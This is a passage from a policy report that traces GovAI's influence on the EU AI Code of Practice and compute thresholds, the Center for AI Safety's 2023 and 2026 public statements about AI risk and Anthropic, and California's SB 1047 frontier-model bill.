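| Give regulators information and protect whistleblowers | Send frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office; not punishing whistleblowers is an example of a healthy culture | Close on reporting, weaker on whistleblowers |
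| Avoid large jumps in ability between models | Estimate when a model will pass the highest risk tier reached so far | Loose |
| Give an authority power to punish, and perhaps to license | No licence; the Act itself provides for enforcement | Punishment only |

The two texts in the table resemble each other, and Anderljung's name is on both. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) goes further and says that the Code was among the initiatives that drew on its researchers' "outputs and expertise". That is clear for Anderljung, whose job was drafting the Code. It is plausible, but not shown, that the 2023 paper supplied any particular clause. The chapter's ten commitments name a report by the think tank RAND as guidance on protecting model weights, but no GovAI paper.

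Some of the close matches have a simpler explanation: the Act already required evaluation, risk assessment and incident reports, so any competent drafters would have included them. GovAI's influence is more likely to show in the parts that go beyond the Act's wording, such as risk tiers, outside evaluators and the division of responsibility within a company.

Company governance is probably the best candidate for GovAI's influence. The contents page of the first draft lists risk ownership, checks on whether a company follows its framework, and assessments by independent experts. Anderljung's working group covered all three subjects. GovAI researchers had argued in 2024 that frontier developers should have internal audit teams, which give a board its own view of risks that managers might play down. The final chapter provides for an internal audit function "or equivalent". But banks and many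 other companies have had internal auditors for decades, so the drafters could have taken the idea directly from them.

GovAI may also have influenced how specific the Code is. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and four co-authors, including Anderljung and Garfinkel, compared broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with detailed rules that specify which test to run. They favoured starting with principles and described when regulators should make the rules more specific.

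The first draft of the Code outlined three layers of detail, the last being key performance indicators. The final chapter has only commitments and measures. The change fits GovAI's advice, but company lobbying or a shortage of agreed tests could also explain it.

Licensing is the only idea that clearly was not adopted in the rules. A company tells the AI Office what it has decided and why, but does not wait for permission.

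### Compute thresholds

A rule for frontier models needs a way to identify them before anyone has trained or tested them. One method is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one multiplication.

GovAI has worked on the regulation of computing power for years. In a 2024 report, its researchers and others explained why governments find computing power easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Officials can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and few companies make the most advanced chips. They also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

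Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP (1 followed by 26 zeros) as an example of a threshold. Such a threshold is simple and objective, and developers know in advance whether they will exceed it. A company that can afford that much computation can probably afford to comply.

They also explained how a threshold goes out of date. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then need only a tenth as much, 10^25, in about three years and four months:

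10^26 ÷ 2^3.32 ≈ 10^25

A fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss the later model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time. They pointed to another gap, since someone could take an open model just below the threshold and train it further.

Governments soon adopted thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the same number in their paper three months earlier, but this is weak evidence that the paper influenced the order. They mentioned 10^26 partly because it was thought to exceed the computation used for any existing model, and officials looking for a round number could have reasoned the same way.

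The EU chose a lower figure, 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this poses systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

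GovAI researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published a forecast of this kind in 2025, covering various thresholds through 2028. The chairs did not name the source of their estimate. Because Anderljung was one of them, the GovAI forecast is a plausible source, though it may not have been the only one.

As chips get cheaper, more developers pass the 10^25 threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier, while better algorithms may give models below it dangerous abilities. Training thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses each time it answers a question, which can make it more capable. Toby Ord, a GovAI director, examined that problem in 2025.

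### Advice on safety frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. This gave GovAI a new audience, because its researchers already studied such policies. By its own account, GovAI gave some of the companies feedback on their drafts. In November 2024 it held a conference on the frameworks with the UK AI Security Institute, where 100 people from companies, universities and civil society discussed 51 papers.

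Some of GovAI's research is about how to judge a framework. It published a grading rubric in 2024, and worked with the Institute on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is an argument from inability. For example, a developer might show that a model is too poor at hacking to make cyberattacks much more dangerous. Once the model becomes good at hacking, that argument no longer holds, and the developer must show that its safeguards are strong enough.

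In 2025 GovAI researchers criticised policies that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model. If every developer reasons that the danger exists anyway and that its own model adds little to it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all.

In 2025, GovAI's Aidan Homewood and colleagues wrote about third-party compliance reviews, which check whether a company does what it promised in its framework. These reviews do not assess whether the framework is good enough, so a company could pass by following a weak one.

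The EU Code covers both questions but lets the company answer them. Once a model is on the market, signatories must assess at least every 12 months whether their framework is adequate and whether they are following it. They bring in outside assurance only "as appropriate", so the Code does not require the independent reviews that GovAI studied. The Code's first draft already included the adherence checks by November 2024, before Homewood and colleagues published their paper, so the paper cannot have been the source. Anderljung may have known of the idea earlier, however.

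GovAI's effect on companies is harder to judge than its effect on the Code, which has named drafters and a public first version to compare with the last. GovAI says that companies ask for its expertise when writing their policies, but its annual reports do not name the companies or identify a provision that changed. This supports a claim that companies consulted GovAI, which is weaker than a report that they adopted its advice. An acknowledgement in a company's framework would show only that the company had asked for comments. An earlier draft, or a statement of what the company changed and why, would be better evidence.

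### Putting a number on one risk

GovAI researcher Luca Righetti published a report on AI and bioterrorism in December 2025. Several companies test whether their AI models have biological knowledge that someone could misuse, but the test scores do not measure how much harm is likely. Righetti built a simple model to estimate likely harm from those scores. It combined historical cases, expert estimates and reference class forecasting, which predicts an event from how often similar events have happened.

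Righetti's main calculation started with a 0.15% chance each year that an attacker acting alone causes an epidemic. Righetti then assumed that AI would raise by ten percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who could make a dangerous pathogen, and that it would also help them plan an attack. Together, these assumptions raised the yearly chance to 1.0%.

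A yearly chance of 0.15% means one epidemic in about 670 years on average, while 1.0% means one in 100 years. GovAI gives the difference as 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. Expected deaths are an average over good and bad years, and in most years there would be none. Dividing them by the increase in probability gives the average size of the epidemics behind the estimate:

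12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

The result therefore depends on rare but enormous events, about which there is little data. It also depends on the assumption of ten percentage points, which was a scenario, not a measurement of what any AI system does. Safeguards could lower the risk significantly, and AI that made worse pathogens possible would raise it.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) reviewed the report. Their median estimates were similar to Righetti's, but all of them were very uncertain. Because they were reviewing his figures, their agreement is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would have been.

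Righetti's report may be most useful for locating disagreements, because someone who thinks 1.0% is too high can say which assumption is wrong. Its method is one way to estimate the probability and severity of harm, as the EU Code calls for companies to do, but the report appeared five months after the Code and could not have shaped it. GovAI plans further work to help set the thresholds at which companies should act.

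GovAI took part in a separate forecasting study, which found that AI had already passed levels of ability in biology that experts had not expected until after 2030. Thresholds that seemed remote when a company wrote its framework may therefore need attention sooner than planned.

### The fellowships

GovAI also reaches government and industry through the people it trains. Its three-month fellowship had 670 applicants in 2023 and 18,000 in 2025. Fellows carry out a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people who work in the field.

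GovAI gives two figures for the number of fellows in 2025. Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report gives 74, while the chapter on training gives 81. The larger figure fits better with the 125% increase that GovAI reports from 36 fellows in 2024, since 74 would be an increase of 106%. Garfinkel may have left out some people who did not take part full time or did not finish, but GovAI does not explain the difference. If 81 is correct, there was about one place for every 220 applications.

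About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Recent fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum. Earlier fellows went to the US Department of Commerce and the EU AI Office, which supervises the companies that sign the Code.

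These results do not show how much the fellowship itself achieves, because a programme that accepts fewer than one applicant in 200 picks people who would probably have done well without it. In a survey reported by GovAI, former fellows estimated on average that the fellowship had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But they can only guess what would have happened otherwise, and gratitude may inflate their estimates. It would be more informative to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, whose names GovAI must have.

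GovAI also lends staff to governments. Some have worked part-time or full-time in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and in the AI Security Institute. Two went to the OECD to support its Strategic Foresight Unit. Secondments give busy departments expertise they may not be able to hire. They also let an outside organisation's staff help with policy from the inside, which is a good reason for departments to publish who is on loan and what they work on.

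### Four careers

*Markus Anderljung* was a consultant at EY in Sweden and then GovAI's deputy director. Before working on the EU Code, he was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist. Of the four, he is the best-documented link between GovAI's research and a text with legal weight.

Jade Leung, who had helped to lead GovAI, was at OpenAI when *Frontier AI Regulation* came out and was one of its six lead authors. Leung later became an adviser to the British prime minister. In November 2025 Leung spoke at a GovAI event on what had happened since the Bletchley summit.

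Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, left for DeepMind in 2021 but stayed on GovAI's advisory board until 2024, when the advisory board became a formal board of directors. For about three years, he therefore worked for a leading AI developer while helping to guide an institute that studied how to regulate such developers.

Nitarshan Rajkumar, another vice-chair for the safety chapter, was not on GovAI's staff but has written papers with its researchers. He co-founded the UK AI Security Institute, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. By November 2025, four months after the Code came out, he was working on international policy at Anthropic, which has signed it.

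### A loaded name, a closed market and a small circle

Critics of the term "frontier AI" argue that it suggests new land that pioneers have a right to claim, which can make a company's expansion sound heroic and inevitable. They also say it draws attention to what the next model might do and away from the harm that existing systems cause, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs.

The term "frontier AI" spread quickly in 2023. Weeks after the paper appeared, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and that autumn the British government focused its summit on frontier AI. People from three of those four companies had helped write the paper, so it is hard to say whether the companies adopted the term from the paper or were already using it.

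A more practical complaint is that the term "frontier AI" is vague. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was not precise enough for regulation, and some of them would have preferred to define frontier AI by its novelty instead of its danger. They also said that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, and that their proposals were meant to complement that work. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead of "frontier", so its legal duties do not depend on the metaphor, but the problem of deciding which models to cover remains.

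Licensing could also protect the companies that already lead, because a new competitor may not be able to afford the lawyers, tests and security that a large company can. This looks worse when employees of the leading companies help to make the proposal. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that licences could concentrate power and that companies might capture their regulator. They suggested countering these risks with subsidies for smaller developers, exemptions for models that pose little risk and strong action against abuses of market power.

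These remedies are sensible, but a government could easily adopt the licence without the subsidy. The EU avoided this problem by not requiring a licence, and the Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies. The remaining difficulty is the 10^25 threshold, which concerns the chairs. If it doesn't change, duties designed for 5 to 15 companies will apply to many that have far less money.

The complaint about a small circle of like-minded people has the most evidence. Of the nine people who drafted the safety chapter, only Anderljung worked for GovAI, but at least three others had ties to its research. Rajkumar had written papers with its staff. Anka Reuel led a paper that GovAI listed among its highlights of 2024. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, for which Garfinkel was a writer. Footnotes show similar ties. For an overview of possible requirements, *From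 Principles to Rules* refers readers to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and to a CSET article by Helen Toner, a GovAI director, and Tim Fist, a co-author of that 2023 paper.

People who know one another can share blind spots. For example, they may all consider catastrophic risk the central question and give less thought to workers or consumers. But few people understood both frontier models and regulation in 2024, and the Commission would have lost much of that expertise if it had excluded everyone with ties to GovAI. The drafters also included Schaake, whose background is in politics, and hundreds of outsiders could comment.

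Consultation only partly answers the complaint, because the chairs decided which comments to accept. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed stronger protections against capture, including involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking and making regulators wait before joining a company they had regulated. The chairs were independent experts, not regulators, but a similar waiting period for people who draft codes would answer part of the complaint.

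## What did the Center for AI Safety's public statements change?

GovAI's papers reach a small audience of specialists, but CAIS has twice tried to reach almost everyone at once, with the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023 and the MisAnthropic Statement in November 2026. Both times it released a very short text, already signed by eminent people, when journalists and officials were paying attention to AI. The 2023 statement is a single 22-word sentence about a danger, and the 2026 statement is three sentences, totalling 69 words, about a company.

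### The sentence of May 2023

CAIS published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement gives no probability, timeframe or explanation of how AI might cause extinction, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

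The statement also proposes no policy. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that CAIS had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list would dilute the message. Two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter received tens of thousands of signatures, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

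In a short preface, CAIS wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A researcher who worries in private may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, but that fear is easier to overcome once hundreds of respected colleagues have signed. This works only if people who disagree about remedies can all accept the text, which is a good reason to leave remedies out.

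All three company heads signed this time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, also signed, as did Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Yann LeCun of Meta, the third winner of that award, did not sign. He replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet.

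The list of names showed that serious people held the view, but not how common it was. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Concern was widespread, though many researchers thought the danger remote, and the typical estimate was 5%.

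### How officials used it

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023. She used it to introduce a proposal for a global framework on AI, including an expert panel modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. She also promoted the technology in the same part of the speech, offering European startups the use of the EU's supercomputers.

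The speech clearly shows that the statement was cited, which is the weakest level of uptake, but it is poor evidence that the statement changed European law. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and European Parliament committees had backed duties for foundation models on 11 May 2023, almost three weeks before CAIS published the statement.

In Britain, the timing gives more reason to think CAIS's statement had an effect. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said within days that his government was looking "very carefully" at it, and on 7 June he announced the summit that met at Bletchley Park in November. But Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, before they signed CAIS's statement, and the joint statement after that meeting already mentioned existential threats. Their private access to Sunak may have mattered more than their signatures.

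Sunak quoted the sentence in full in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit. He described the loss of human control as the most unlikely and extreme case, noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and told the public not to lose sleep over it. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU agreed at Bletchley referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not mention extinction.

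The US Congress, too, discussed the subject before the statement came out. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about having once said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 July the same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had all signed the statement by then. Amodei spoke mainly about a nearer danger, that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years. Senators would probably have invited these witnesses without the statement, since one ran a leading AI company and the other two were among the best-known researchers in the field.

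The statement most plausibly affected what officials felt able to say in 2023. A prime minister who raises human extinction on his own authority risks sounding alarmist, but he can safely quote hundreds of experts. Nothing in the record shows that a government adopted a particular rule because of the statement, and such an effect would be hard to show because the statement proposed no rules.

The statement's effect on public opinion is also hard to judge, because a Reuters/Ipsos poll published about two weeks earlier found that 61% of Americans already thought AI could threaten civilisation.

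### Did the warning distract from present harms?

Many critics of the statement did not dispute that the technology was dangerous, but objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and false arrests based on facial recognition. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, and added that fear of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

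Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied to CAIS the day after publication in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that governments should build institutions to deal with present risks, and that the same institutions would be the best preparation for future ones. Hendrycks accepted that present harms were urgent but wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so they did not have to choose between present and future ones.

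Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines about AI causing catastrophe, some about its present harms, such as bias, and others about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how much the groups worried about different risks.

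The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. In every group, present harms worried people more than catastrophe did. This suggests that people do not have a fixed amount of attention to divide between the two.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but Hoes and Gilardi measured only what members of the public said soon after reading a few headlines. A legislature has a limited number of hearing days and a newspaper a limited number of pages, so warnings of extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if readers can worry about both. The laws of the period show little sign of this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had sections on civil rights, workers and privacy as well as on dangerous models, and the AI Act kept its bans on practices such as social scoring.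 The warnings may still have had a subtler effect, for example on which experts officials invited to Bletchley.

The experiments also did not test whether the warning made the companies look good. A product that could end humanity sounds powerful, and an executive who signs a warning looks responsible without promising anything. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the year before to soften the AI Act. The lobbying came before Altman signed the warning, so it does not prove bad faith, but it shows that a company can take the risk of extinction seriously and still resist rules on its own products.

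The suspicion lasted. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) listed marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture among the reasons to doubt AI companies as messengers. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, still thought people should take the companies' warnings seriously.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

CAIS's second statement is about that suspicion. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), more than any previous IPO.

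CAIS at first understated its role in the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it wrote that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later its newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026), described the statement as "led by CAIS". The newsletter's account is the right one, since the statement's website directs journalists and the public to CAIS email addresses.

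*The MisAnthropic Statement* contains four allegations:

- Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control, but is racing to build it first.
- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.
- It has "quietly weakened" its safety pledges.
- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

The conclusion is that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

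An early version of the list had 92 names. It included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, as well as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal. Several founders of AI companies also signed, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. That early list did not include Hinton, Bengio or anyone who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

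The coalition was much stranger than the one of 2023. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that it brought safety researchers together with accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the accelerationist movement, is on the same list as three leaders of PauseAI, a campaign to halt development of the most powerful systems. Hendrycks said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for the world.

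According to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November and more than 1,000 by 24 November.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch and signed the statement, had given one reason in *Anthropic delenda est* for singling out Anthropic when its competitors are building the same technology. Elmore argued that Anthropic, by presenting itself as the careful company, has spread the unproven idea that someone can build superintelligence safely. On this view, a reputation for safety is itself harmful because it makes the whole race look respectable.

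### What the record shows on each charge

Anthropic had answered versions of all four charges before the statement appeared. On the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei also promised that business and political pressure would not determine how fast it develops AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026).

Neither side disputes that Anthropic warns of AI's dangers while building it. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CAIS adds that Anthropic also presented self-improving AI to these investors as a core advantage.

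Anthropic's defence is that the race would continue if it stopped alone. In a policy adopted in February 2026 and quoted by PC Gamer, it warned that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A year earlier, GovAI researchers had used almost the same premise to argue the opposite, that a competitor's release is no reason to relax safeguards.

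The disagreement is about whether a cautious company makes the race safer by taking part in it. Nate Soares, a signatory who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admitted to having no confident answer in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026). But Soares argued that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly make it necessary. Anthropic could reply that Amodei has published two essays on slowing the frontier and that the company is asking Congress for a law, though critics object to what it is asking for.

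The record partly supports the charge of weakened pledges. Under an earlier version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would stop training if a model reached a fixed level of ability, unless the company could be sure the model was safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 in favour of more flexible responses.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". It also lists new measures, including published risk reports and a move towards external review. Many outsiders still concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, according to *Anthropic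 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary.

The word "quietly" is harder to defend, at least for February's change, because Anthropic published the new policy and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained to *Time* magazine why the company no longer wanted to make "unilateral commitments". CAIS's press release cites the February revision, so it is evidently one of the changes the statement's signatories had in mind.

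CAIS had also described the change differently nearer the time. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, it described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. The newsletter's explanation is competition between companies, while the November statement's is one company's character. The two explanations are compatible but point to different remedies. A law that binds every developer would address competition between companies, whereas moving customers or staff from Anthropic to a competitor would not.

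*Safety as a brand.* In September 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This compares Anthropic with other companies, while the statement's claim that Anthropic is not safe is absolute, so both could be true. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises Anthropic, came close to holding both views in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He credited the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost and with a relatively strong safety culture, but considered that culture still inadequate.

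Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also made the charge about branding, but for different reasons. Khlaaf said Anthropic had dropped a "veneer of safety" once it stopped being useful, and that the company had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary failures of existing chatbots. This repeats the distraction argument of 2023, but against a company that CAIS was accusing for nearly the opposite reason.

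Anthropic's public record on lobbying is mixed. In 2024 it asked for changes that narrowed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored, and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed SB 53, a less strict Californian law.

The newest dispute is over a draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote and someone leaked in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted its published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), but thought that a company circulating a bill was showing what it would settle for. He thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others,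 and that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

Replacing state laws with one national law would make compliance easier for Anthropic and its competitors, but a strong national law could also protect the public better than differing state laws. Whether the draft was "self-serving" therefore depends on how strong its federal duties were compared with the state laws it would have replaced.

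### Looking for an effect in 2026

CAIS timed its statement to Anthropic's stock-market debut, so the share price is the obvious place to look for an effect. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and finished the first day at $97.17, up 17% from the sale price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day.

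The statement is an unlikely cause of the fall from the opening price, because it had been public since the day before and the fall took only about half an hour. Tangermann listed other pressures on the price, including a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and worries about the debt behind new data centres. The shares might have risen further without the statement, but nobody can tell from one day's trading. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew that the company considered its technology a possible threat to humanity.

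Public attention is no clearer a measure, because it had surged two months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of putting competition ahead of safety. According to Newton, Coxon's post received 159 million views. In CAIS's own newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (*AISN #81*, 2026) attributed the surge to that post and to calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies.

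Demonstrators also gathered at the debut to demand a ban on AI that can build more capable AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complained that they were far too friendly and that their signs treated Anthropic as an ally in need of a scolding. Any reporter or investor who thought worse of the company that week could have been reacting to the demonstration, to Coxon or to the statement.

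Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had published the second of the two essays, which set out what AI legislation should contain and some steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The essay continues the argument of the first, which had appeared by October, and this is a reason not to count it as a response to the statement.

### A shared warning and an accusation

| | Statement on AI Risk | MisAnthropic Statement |
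|---|---|---|
| Subject | A danger from AI in general | The conduct of one company |
| Request | Make the danger a global priority | Reject the company's attempt to gain power |
| Leading AI companies | The heads of three signed | One was the target |
| Official use | Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted it | None evident in the first weeks |
| Other measurable effect | None that can be separated from earlier events | None that can be separated from other news |

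The 2023 statement got much of its force from the company leaders who signed it. When people who profit from a technology say it could be catastrophic, others find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance or envy. Officials could also quote the statement without taking sides against anyone. But it contained no commitment that a signatory could break, so critics could not accuse Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of going back on their word when they continued to build more powerful models.

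The 2026 statement makes claims that people can check, so Anthropic has specific accusations to respond to, and its accusers can be held responsible for any that are wrong. It may also reach people the first statement did not try to influence, such as engineers deciding where to work. A company that depends on its reputation for safety has more to lose from such an accusation than one that never claimed to be careful.

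But an accusation is harder for a government to use. A minister who quoted it would be confronting a large company, and it proposes no measure to adopt. It is also unclear what rejecting Anthropic's attempt would involve. Investors could refuse to buy the shares, and customers could switch to a competitor that may be no safer. The coalition would struggle to be more specific, since Verdon and the leaders of PauseAI want opposite things from the law. Hendrycks has also said some groups were afraid to sign.

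CAIS's impartiality is easier to question than it was in 2023. Its president used to work for xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Hendrycks has personal ties to xAI. Anthropic's defenders therefore have a reason to ask why the statement names only one developer, though these ties do not make any of the four charges false. The 2023 sentence was much harder to question in this way because the heads of three competing companies had signed it.

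## What has the Center for AI Safety achieved through bills, benchmarks and national security work?

On 7 February 2024, eight months after the Statement on AI Risk, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill proposed many rules, whereas the statement had proposed none. Its three sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to write it, while the legislator who introduces the bill is called its author.

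### What SB 1047 would have required

According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered only very large models, those whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that adapted such a model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 further operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

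Wiener's bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

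The duties followed the life of a model:

- *Before training*, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.
- *Before release*, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
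- *Every year*, it had to review the protocol, send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor.

Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

Wiener softened the central duty during 2024. In June the protocol still had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but the later text required "reasonable care". That standard requires a developer to behave as a careful company would, which is the ordinary test in negligence law, rather than vouch for a result.

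Under the June version of the bill, the attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The attorney general could use these powers only after harm had occurred or when public safety was in imminent danger.

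### Who wanted it, and why the governor refused

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The state senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it would slow progress and that regulation should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes, then cautiously approved of the bill after some of them were made.

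Much of the argument was about people the bill did not directly regulate. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, thanked the governor for protecting "small entrepreneurs and academia", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Small entrepreneurs rarely spend $100 million on training one model, but many build on models whose weights a large company has published, and they feared that such companies would stop publishing weights.

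Supporters could answer part of this, because the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's own control, so nobody would have had to build a kill switch into downloaded copies. A website arguing for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, added that developers could still publish weights after testing for highly hazardous abilities. When testing, however, developers would have had to consider what other people might do to a copy, which is hard to predict for a model that anyone can retrain. The fear was exaggerated for most models but reasonable for the most capable ones.

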